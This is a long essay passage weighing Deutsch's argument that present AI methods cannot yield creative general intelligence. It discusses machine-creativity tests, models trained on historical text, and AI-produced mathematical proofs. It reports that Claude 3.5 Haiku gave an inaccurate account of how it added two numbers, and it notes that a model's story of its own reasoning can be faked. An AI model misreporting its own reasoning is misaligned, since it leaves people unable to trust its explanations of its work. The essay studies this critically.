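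This objection is stronger than the one about dark matter, because selection can work with very poor judges as long as they do better than chance. If a judge picks the better of two programs only 51 per cent of the time, the majority verdict from 10,000 comparisons with independent errors will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if no program short of an AGI is any closer to being one than another, the judge can only guess, and more comparisons will not help. So Deutsch's case against searching for the program depends on his claim that universality comes all at once.

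### What evolution did without a theory

Evolution produced creative minds without understanding anything and without a judge of general intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that this method has worked once, even though passing a Turing test was not the goal. Taken strictly, Deutsch's argument about judges would rule out the evolution of people.

Deutsch argues that creativity evolved because it helped people preserve what their group already knew. Early humans and their ancestors passed on skills such as making clothes and campfires by imitation, which in his view already takes creative guesswork. The benefits of innovation cannot have driven this evolution, he argues, because for hundreds of thousands of years almost nothing changed within a lifetime, and in a typical generation nobody gained from progress.

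On this account, creativity evolved because it helped people copy one another faithfully, and they began to use it widely for new ideas only much later. This is a problem for step 2, because pre-training also rewards a system for reproducing what people have produced. If pressure to copy once led to the ability to explain, it is hard to rule out that it could do so again.

A defender can point out that children learn from far less material than language models do. Pinker told Walker that a child needs about three years to learn to speak, while GPT-4 would need the equivalent of 30,000. He and Deutsch agreed that children manage this by forming explanations of what people mean. A learner with few examples has to guess at speakers' purposes, whereas patterns may be enough for one with trillions of words. This is a good reason to think that pre-training puts less pressure on a learner to form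 explanations than human childhood does, but it does not show that pre-training puts no such pressure on it.

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch asks whether people could repeat the process on a computer by having AGIs evolve from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He answers that such an experiment, if it succeeded, would be "the most immoral in history", because nobody knows how to get that result without causing vast suffering. Nor does anyone know how to stop the new minds from settling into a static culture, as our ancestors did.

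On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the experimenters could not stop the simulation once a general intelligence had appeared. Deutsch replied that there would be no clear moment when suffering began to matter. He imagines a long period in which creatures were already suffering and had genuine creativity, but used all of it to absorb the customs of their group and had none left to improve their lives.

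Deutsch objects to the experiment on moral grounds, and in doing so he concedes that it might succeed. If it can, people need a theory of creativity to create minds decently, and perhaps quickly, but a careless builder could create one without a theory. The builder might not even notice, since on Deutsch's account the creativity of the first such minds would produce no visible results.

Simulating human evolution would still be enormously difficult in practice. Roughly 250,000 generations separate living people from the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees. If each generation had 10,000 breeding adults, that makes 2.5 billion lives, and the simulation would have to supply a brain, a body and surroundings for each. It might also need to reproduce the conditions that made creativity useful, which Deutsch says nobody knows. We also can't infer from one evolutionary success how often such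 a process fails.

### Building first and explaining later

Turing, whom Deutsch admires, expected that engineers might build a working machine by largely experimental methods and be unable to describe satisfactorily how it operates. He wanted to allow such machines in his imitation game (Turing, 1950). A modern language model fits this description well. Its makers choose the training procedure, which many people regard as a form of variation and selection, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows.

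In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study tracing what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another determined that the last digit had to be 5, and the model combined the two results to reach 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the carry-the-one method taught in schools. Nobody had designed the method it actually used, and language models had been adding numbers for years before anyone could describe in this detail how one of them did it.

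One of the readers quoted by Deep Dish raised a version of this case, remembering it as long division. The blogger answered that such findings had no bearing on the argument because AGI will be completely different from a language model. That may be true, but step 2 is supposed to establish it. The better reply is that addition, unlike creating explanations, has a right answer, so training could stumble on a new way to add by rewarding every correct sum. The blogger makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. It could play an enormous number of games and find out each time whether it had won, and almost nothing in ordinary life gives such clear feedback.

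The case therefore shows that people can build machines that have some abilities before they understand those abilities, though creativity may not be one of them.

Deutsch's comparison with the bodily humours comes from medicine, where the history of vaccination does not fully support either side. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. Jenner had heard that people who caught cowpox did not get smallpox, guessed that cowpox protected them, and tested the guess without a good theory of why it would work. However, doctors had no comparable vaccines against other diseases until Louis Pasteur and his contemporaries understood more about germs. Vaccination became a general method only with that understanding, which gives Deutsch's position some support because AGI researchers also want generality.

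### What comes all at once

Deutsch expects generality in AI to come in a jump, as it did in computing. He told Pinker that half a century ago a washing machine ran on electronics that could do nothing else. Today it contains a universal computer, because programming a general-purpose chip became cheaper than designing a special circuit. Pinker replied that nobody would want to play video games on a washing machine. He argued that intelligence depends on particular knowledge and goals, and that specialised systems will usually be more efficient. Deutsch agreed that the parts that deal with the outside world will stay specialised, but still thought it convenient to make the underlying computation general.

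Logic gates, the basic components of computers, give a more exact example of the jump. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. There are 16 possible functions of two inputs, but circuits made only of AND and OR gates can compute just 4 of them, however many gates they have, because changing an input from 0 to 1 in such a circuit can never change the output from 1 to 0. Adding NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1, makes it possible to compute all 16, as well as every function of any larger number of inputs.

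Someone who measured progress by counting functions would have seen none for a million gates and then all of it at once. But the earlier gates were still needed, because NOT gates alone can also compute only 4 of the 16 functions. A system can therefore gain abilities suddenly even if its parts were assembled gradually. To support the claim, reported by Deutsch and Siskin, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, Deutsch has to show that present AI supplies none of the parts, and he cannot infer that from the jump to universality.

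The same problem affects Deutsch's argument from DNA, that the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests a single idea may be missing. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The genetic difference would then show only that the fourth is small. Deutsch does think apes have much of the necessary hardware. He told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could make the intricate changes to its neurons. But he attributes the whole difference to the program, and denies that apes have even a limited form of creativity.

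Patel tested this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and leaps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do so. That looks like a conjecture followed by an experiment. Deutsch answered that a wolf running through a forest constantly meets arrangements of trees it has never seen, and copes because its genes contain a very sophisticated program. Another wolf in its place would do the same. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making matters briefly worse in order to escape. The reply is plausible for wolves, but Deutsch did not say how an observer could tell limited creativity from a sufficiently good program.

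#### Universal computers and universal explainers

A laptop is a universal computer, but it does not explain anything. A universal explainer must also be able to create whatever knowledge it lacks, including knowledge of how to think about an unfamiliar subject. The theory of computation does not imply that anything has this ability. Deutsch thinks people have it without limit, mainly because he has never seen a good explanation of why some concept should be beyond their understanding.

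Deutsch discussed with Patel the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some truths may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied that any special organ an alien needed for such thoughts would be a kind of computer, which people could build and connect to their brains. He concluded that only speed and memory limit what humans can understand.

Critics answer that such limits, when large enough, amount to differences in kind. In 2016 three computer scientists published a proof about whole numbers that took up 200 terabytes. Someone reading 20 characters a second would need more than 300,000 years to read it. Any competent reader could check a single step, but nobody can hold the whole proof in mind or see from it why the result is true. A person can therefore be able to carry out a computation without understanding its result. Someone with a vastly enlarged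 memory might understand it, but then the enlarged system would have the understanding, and people do not yet have such memories.

When Patel mentioned that some Americans cannot read the expiry date on a driving licence, Deutsch said that a problem affecting so many people must lie in what they have learned, not in their brains. Brett Hall, he said, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied with studies in which identical twins raised apart had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of the twins might affect how adults treat them. In a separate discussion with Deutsch, Pinker noted that heritability figures describe differences within a group and cannot be applied to one person's intelligence. They therefore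 cannot show what anyone could learn in principle.

Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. A mind's potential, given unlimited time, memory and help, may well be all or nothing, but what it achieves in an afternoon with the knowledge it has is a matter of degree. Evolution and engineers select for that achievement. Deutsch's own account of prehistory includes such degrees. He told Patel that creativity was at first in use but ran out of resources very quickly, and that each generation could pass on slightly more than the one before. If so, natural selection had something to work on before creativity produced visible results, and a judge who was right 51 per cent of the time might have had something to detect.

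### Ruling methods out without a theory

In a 2024 interview with Hall and Naval, Deutsch heard that a journalist had quoted him as saying that Popper proves AI cannot be superintelligent. He denied it, saying that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, because nobody can prove something about a thing they cannot define. This was a fair correction, but it raises a difficulty for step 2. If nobody knows how creativity works, it is not obvious how anybody can know that gradient descent on a large network will never produce it.

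Deutsch gave the defender's answer in the same conversation: questions like this have to be decided by argument because proof is not available. In his view, even mathematicians only conjecture about which truths are necessary. So a critical rationalist can sincerely claim that present methods will not lead to AGI, and act on that claim, while admitting that it could be false. It has the same standing as any other conjecture that has survived criticism. People who demand proof have none for their own beliefs either, including the belief that scaling will succeed.

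The answer justifies making the claim, but how much anyone should rely on the claim depends on how well it has survived testing. Deutsch supplied a suitable test on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that a theory that something is impossible makes sense only if it explains why. His explanation is that systems trained towards fixed objectives cannot create new ones, and that predetermined functions never add up to generality. Evolution is a serious counterexample to any broad version of this, because it selected only for reproduction yet produced people who create new objectives. A narrower version, about companies' current training methods, escapes the counterexample. But it needs details about what such training can and cannot produce, which are hard to supply without a theory of creativity.

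Deep Dish compares the hope that reinforcement learning will lead to AGI with the hope that a smashed coffee cup will bounce back onto the desk and fuse together. The blogger writes that neither is "fundamentally impossible", but nobody plans for the cup to reassemble. The comparison is unfair to people who hope for AGI from reinforcement learning, because physicists have a theory that explains why broken cups stay broken and how tiny the chance of the reverse is, while nobody has a comparable theory of creativity and neural networks.

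Deutsch also told Pinker that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon. On his own view, this can be only weak evidence that AGI is far off, because he thinks that universality arrives in a single jump and that better AI does not count as progress towards it. If so, there would be no more signs of AGI the day before the breakthrough than a century earlier. The absence of signs would be stronger evidence if progress towards AGI were gradual.

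## What would show that a machine is creative

Even if the breakthrough gives no warning, people will want to recognise it once it has happened. Deutsch distrusts tests of general intelligence because a test defines success in advance, while a generally intelligent mind, as he understands it, chooses its own problems and might decide to do something other than the test.

### A test that the candidate can refuse

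In his 2019 essay, Deutsch imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. A pupil who passes has obeyed the school. Language models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Their makers trained them to refuse some requests, so those refusals are not evidence of independence.

Deutsch objects mainly to testing as a way of building a mind. He expects it to be counterproductive and perhaps immoral, as he thinks it is in educating children. He shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one, but adds that this will not help anybody make one. The Decoder quotes his answer to how we know that people are general intelligences: "By telling their story." In his view, thinking is mainly choosing motivations, and a person's history shows those choices better than a score does.

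An examiner can learn little from a failed test if the candidate may have refused it or lost interest. So a follower of Deutsch who cites a model's poor marks as proof that it lacks creativity is relying on evidence that is weak by Deutsch's own account. Success is more informative, and Deutsch has agreed that one particular success would convince him.

### What Deutsch granted to Altman

On 24 September 2025, Altman visited the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in its author by live link from Oxford.

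Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports several conditions in Altman's question. GPT-8 would work out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum theory with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it chose the problem and solved it. Its answer would still look like the output of a language model, but it would really have solved the problem. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch's reply: "I think it would, yes."

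Deutsch granted less than some of the coverage suggests. He agreed that one imagined case would convince him if it met all the conditions. He did not say that a machine must solve quantum gravity to count as an AGI, which would be an odd requirement since no human has solved it. He also did not say that a correct theory would be enough without the story. SlashGear also presents the exchange as about artificial consciousness, which Altman's question did not mention. But Deutsch did make a concession that matters for step 2, because he did not treat Altman's stipulation that the system would still look like a language model as a reason to say no.

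It would be hard to establish that a machine "really did solve" quantum gravity. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026), a theoretical physicist points out that people already have elaborate candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence to choose between them. A machine's theory would have to wait for the same evidence, possibly for decades. But a machine could show creativity without having solved the problem. Newton's theory of gravity turned out to be false, and nobody thinks him less creative for it. A machine's theory that was new and hard to vary would still be strong evidence of creativity, even if it were later refuted.

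The story is easier to obtain but also easier to fake. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, misreported how it had added two numbers. A model trained on many scientific memoirs could presumably produce a moving account of why it chose quantum gravity, true or not. People are unreliable witnesses too. Over the years, Einstein gave differing accounts of how much a famous experiment on the speed of light had influenced him. Historians can compare such recollections with letters and notebooks. The equivalent for a machine would be a full record of its instructions, intermediate reasoning and failed attempts.

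### The Einstein test

In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported a test proposed by Demis Hassabis. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI*, explains the reasoning behind the test, which is that Hassabis thinks of true creativity as forming a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what humans already know. Albergotti's answer to whether today's models can do this is "probably not". According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis has also said that solving somebody else's conjecture is not enough and that a system should come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

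Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had suggested something similar in 2025. He would test a model on a recent discovery it could not know about and see whether it began to ask the right questions. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected to Hassabis's version because Einstein was so exceptional that the test marks superintelligence rather than general intelligence. Musk is right if the test is meant as a minimum standard, since nearly everybody would fail it. Like Altman's question, it works better as an example of a success that would be convincing.

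Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which became the starting point of general relativity. A system given everything known in 1911 would therefore already have both the problem and that idea. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as a case study to argue that language models cannot supply starting points of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. He also accepts that models can pick the most likely cause from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with symptoms, but he thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

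An earlier cutoff would leave more for the machine to do, but would make its answer harder to mark. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the supposed medium for light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz defended the idea of the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through it, which would cancel the expected signal. Lorentz's mature theory has the same equations and predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so an examiner who compared only equations would have to give both men full marks. Einstein added a different account of space and time that did not need the ether, and the examiner would have to read the machine's explanation to see whether it contained anything similar.

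### Models trained on old text

Several people have trained language models only on text from before a set date. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion fragments of text from before 1931. When somebody asked it about a second world war, its output was that none was coming, though it also included a warning about animosities in Europe. Its developers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each one was according to the model. The improbability rose sharply for events after 1930 and peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

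Some later knowledge still got into Talkie's training data. A book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Despite a filter, Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Its developers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its replies in post-training, so a modern model influenced which answers it was trained to give.

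The programmer Simon Willison lists Hassabis's question about general relativity among the research questions in the developers' report. Talkie cannot be used to answer it, because by 1930 newspapers and journals had been writing about Einstein's theory for years. A later discovery, such as nuclear fission at the end of 1938, would be a fairer test.

Michael Hla's models are closer to what the Einstein test requires. *GPT-1905*, which has 3.29 billion parameters, has learned about Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity. Some later data got into Hla's standard model with a 1900 cutoff, so he trained a stricter one, described in the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and gave it extra physics texts that he had filtered for anachronisms. The planned final stage is "discovery RL", reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.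 It could bring in modern physics without any modern text, because a judge who knows the right answer can use rewards to lead the model towards it.

It is also difficult to show that a cutoff has worked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares such models by bits per byte, roughly the space needed to store each character of a text compressed using the model's predictions. Talkie needed about 41 per cent more space for text from after its cutoff than for earlier text, and GPT-1900 about 40 per cent more. These figures suggest that the models contain much less information about later times. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, shows that such a rise does not prove that a cutoff holds. Relative to a modern model, prediction error on events after 1840 rose by 9 per cent even in a model trained on the history used for the test. An average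 over thousands of sentences would also miss a single leaked paragraph about relativity, which might be all that a model needed.

The models are also weak. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If a model this weak failed to find relativity, we could conclude little about what a strong model could do with the same evidence. Experimenters could add more text to make the model stronger, but they would then have more text to check for leaks. In replies to a forum comment by eqmvii, one reader suggested training a model on everything up to about 2015 and seeing whether it could rediscover language models. That would provide far more text, though much of the groundwork for language models had already been published by then.

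Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* states as fact that language models cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen, because no literature on them exists. It quotes Adam Mastroianni's joke that an AI in ancient Greece would say nobody can land on the Moon because the Moon is a god. But Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the Moon was made of earth, so even an AI limited to Greek ideas would have had more than one theory to draw on. Experiments with old text have not yet settled what a machine could add to the ideas already recorded. An unsolved problem is a cleaner test because its solution cannot have leaked to the machine.

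### What step 2 forbids

Popper judged a scientific theory by what it rules out, since a theory compatible with every possible observation gives us no information about the world. Step 2 rules out quite a lot. It implies that no system made by present training methods, however large, will create new explanatory knowledge, and that nobody will build a system that does so before someone works out how creativity works. One creative language model would refute the first part, and if its makers could not explain its creativity, it would refute the second part too. Hassabis expects an AGI to have a language model as an essential component. Deutsch's statement that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, as summarized by Deutsch and Siskin, rules that out as well.

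By this standard, step 2 does better than the vaguest form of the opposite view, which is that scaling will eventually produce a creative machine. Someone who holds that view without naming a size or a date can answer every failure by pointing to the next model.

Critics nevertheless accuse Deutsch's circle of making a claim that no evidence could refute. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense* grew out of a comment exchange under a video in which Hall said that only humans have explanatory creativity. The critic asked what would show that a non-human system had it. If a machine produced what looked like explanations, the essay argues, Deutsch could always call them mimicry. Hall replied that good scientific explanations must be falsifiable, but that "it's a grave error to demand it in morality or philosophy". He added that the demand for falsifiable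 explanations is not itself falsifiable.

Popper would have agreed with much of this. He regarded his criterion as a proposal about method, and he thought people could criticise an irrefutable philosophical theory by asking whether it solved its problem better than its rivals. That is a good defence of the definition of a person as a universal explainer. The critic treats this definition as a prediction that no non-person will ever explain things without limit, but anything that did so would be a person by definition. Step 2, however, is a prediction about what particular kinds of training will produce. Anyone who relies on it to decide which dangers to prepare for is making a claim about the physical world, and a counterexample would refute that claim however good the argument for it was.

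Deutsch's answer to Altman specifies something that would count against him, at least for step 2, although the essay also says he has never done so. But if the sign of AGI has to be a published theory, as he told Sana, no machine output could refute step 2. The claim would be easier to test if his followers said which answer they accept.

The essay quotes a more troublesome criticism from the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who argues that the hard-to-vary standard is circular because nobody can apply it without already knowing what it is to explain something. Scientists recognise good explanations without an agreed definition, so the standard is still usable. But a judge who is sure that machines cannot explain will easily find some detail in a machine's theory that looks arbitrary. It would help if the judges did not know whether a person or a machine had written the theory.

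Popper accepted some defences of a theory in trouble. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers defended Newton's theory by proposing another planet. This was legitimate because people could look for the planet, and they found Neptune. A defender of step 2 may likewise say that a machine's idea was already in its training data, or that a person supplied it in the instructions, because others can search the data and read the instructions. Saying only that the idea must have been a recombination of something, somewhere, is not legitimate, because the same reply could be used against any result, including Einstein's.

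Another way to protect the claim is to decide, after a machine has done something, that doing it never took creativity. People have done this so often with intelligence that it has a name, the AI effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's summary: "AI is anything that has not been done yet." Sometimes the change of mind is honest, because a machine's success can show that a task needed less than people thought. Deutsch has kept the same definition of creativity throughout, so the charge fits him less well than it fits many other sceptics. Defenders could also say that the machine must have been an AGI all along and that AI therefore still lacks creativity. This would save the definition of AGI, but if present methods had produced the machine, step 2 would be false.

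### Four questions for any result

People can more easily avoid such replies if they agree on what to ask before they see the result. Deutsch's account of creativity suggests four questions.

1. Who chose the problem? The physicist Suvrat Raju says in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* that present models lack scientific taste, the ability to pick a question worth studying. John Sous of Yale makes a related point in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, where he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem but says that interesting physics starts with something confusing. The answer may be mixed. In one experiment described by Sky News Arabia, a researcher named the field of high-energy physics and let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic within it.

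2. Did the system produce a new explanation? A proof, a formula or a molecule can be new and valuable without telling anybody why something is so. Newton's theory patched with a correction for Mercury would fail on this question.

3. Did the system criticise its own ideas? ChatGPT and Claude drafted their paper within hours, but people then spent weeks checking it. When people or a separate checking program weed out the bad guesses, the system has contributed only the conjectures. Better evidence would be a record of a promising idea that the system dropped because of a fault it had found itself.

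4. Does the idea hold beyond the case it was made for? General relativity did more than account for Mercury's drift. It also implied that starlight passing near the Sun should bend by twice the amount that a Newtonian estimate gives, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues used a solar eclipse to check. A machine's explanation should likewise have consequences that nobody put into it, and those consequences should survive a test.

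## What AI results in mathematics and science show

Most of the unsolved problems that AI systems have solved so far are mathematical, partly because software can now check proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

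Some early claims were wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of questions. GPT-5 had only found published solutions. Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) reported a real solution. An internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, who called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics".

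More results followed over the summer, including ten that OpenAI published on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But the company had chosen which results to announce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many problems the model had failed to solve, and called for a set of open problems, fixed in advance, with every failure counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published such a set a month later.

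### Sixty-eight problems fixed in advance

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems. In August 2026 he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, and included a problem only if solving it would have earned a person a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Epoch tested five language models on the set.

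Each model received an exact statement of the conjecture in Lean, along with programming and algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The models had no internet access and received no hints. Each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate program checked that the model had proved the exact statement without adding assumptions.

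OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch had calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. Epoch therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000.

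| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Tree patterns in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
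| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all 172 failed. Its successes don't look like flukes, though, because its six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of problem 126.

The scores may understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. When people and machines later translated it into Lean, it took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

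Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the set, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### How one of the proofs works

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is the easiest of the five to explain. Among guests at a party, a tree is a pattern of acquaintances that connects people without closed loops, such as a chain of four people, or one person who knows three others. The conjecture is that if guests know more than k − 2 of the others on average, the party contains every possible tree of k people.

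Suppose k is 4, and nine guests come in three groups of three. Everyone knows the other two members of their own group and nobody else. The average number of acquaintances is exactly 2, which is k − 2, and the party contains no tree of four people because no group has four members. The threshold therefore cannot be lower. If someone from one group then meets someone from another, the average rises above 2 and both kinds of four-person tree appear. Mathematicians already had an easy proof for parties with twice as many acquaintances, but for more than sixty years nobody could remove the factor of two.

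Astra's proof lines the guests up in every possible order and counts how many people the guest at the front knows. Everyone stands at the front equally often, so the average count is the average number of acquaintances per guest. The proof then fixes a tree and one person in it as the root. An observer walks down each line and stops at every acquaintance of the front guest. At each stop, the observer scores a point if the people up to and including that acquaintance contain a copy of the tree with the front guest as its root.

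The proof shows that the average count exceeds the average score by at most k − 2. If the party does not contain the tree, the observer never scores, so the guests know at most k − 2 people on average. So if they know more than k − 2 people on average, the party must contain the tree.

The bound is easy to see for a tree whose root knows all k − 1 others. The first k − 2 acquaintances in the line score nothing, and every later one scores a point. For other trees, some line-ups break the bound, but it holds on average. Astra proved this by mathematical induction on smaller cases, which is a form of deduction and is unrelated to Hume's problem of induction.

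Erdős and Vera Sós posed this problem, and Bloom, not Astra, selected it. But the proof explains the k − 2 in the theorem, and changing that number would break the argument. Lean did some of the criticism by rejecting faulty and unfinished proofs. However, a Lean check gives little indication of which half-formed approach is worth pursuing, so Astra must have made many of those choices itself during the 20 hours it took.

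It is too early to tell how far the method will reach. Adamczewski and Bloom write that experts have only begun to understand the five solutions. While studying the disproof of problem 1, Bloom found he could restate it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which seemed more natural to him. The idea was therefore good enough for a person to improve.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys them could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem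 In 88 Hours*, the proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations that ignores friction within the fluid. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model took 17 hours to write the result in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports an estimated computing cost of $6 million to $10 million. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

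The Lean proof passed its check, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that his colleagues seem to agree that the result is correct. They agree less about whether it answers the question they cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Lean can't help settle that dispute because it can only check the statement it is given.

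So far, mathematicians have learned little from the proof. The manuscript is 166 pages long, and Gómez-Serrano complained that it does not separate the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Terence Tao of UCLA told CNN that it was like watching the first ten minutes of a film and then skipping to the last ten.

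It is also unclear how much of the approach came from the agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been closing in on the problem with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster told NPR he believes somebody or something tipped OpenAI off about their approach. OpenAI says its agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, and that the pair's work concerned a related problem about the Euler equations. But the company said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even with such a tip, the agents would have had to find a very long proof, so the result is better evidence of skill than of originality.

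Real fluids consist of molecules and do not reach infinite speeds, so the proof shows where the equations stop describing fluids well. It does not supply a better description or a new explanation of anything in nature.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 of the model's manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its subscription service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most of the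 results came from one prompt to one agent.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers roughly one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor successes, or lower, because some of the published proofs will turn out to be wrong.

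The model made at least one serious mistake that it did not catch. Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

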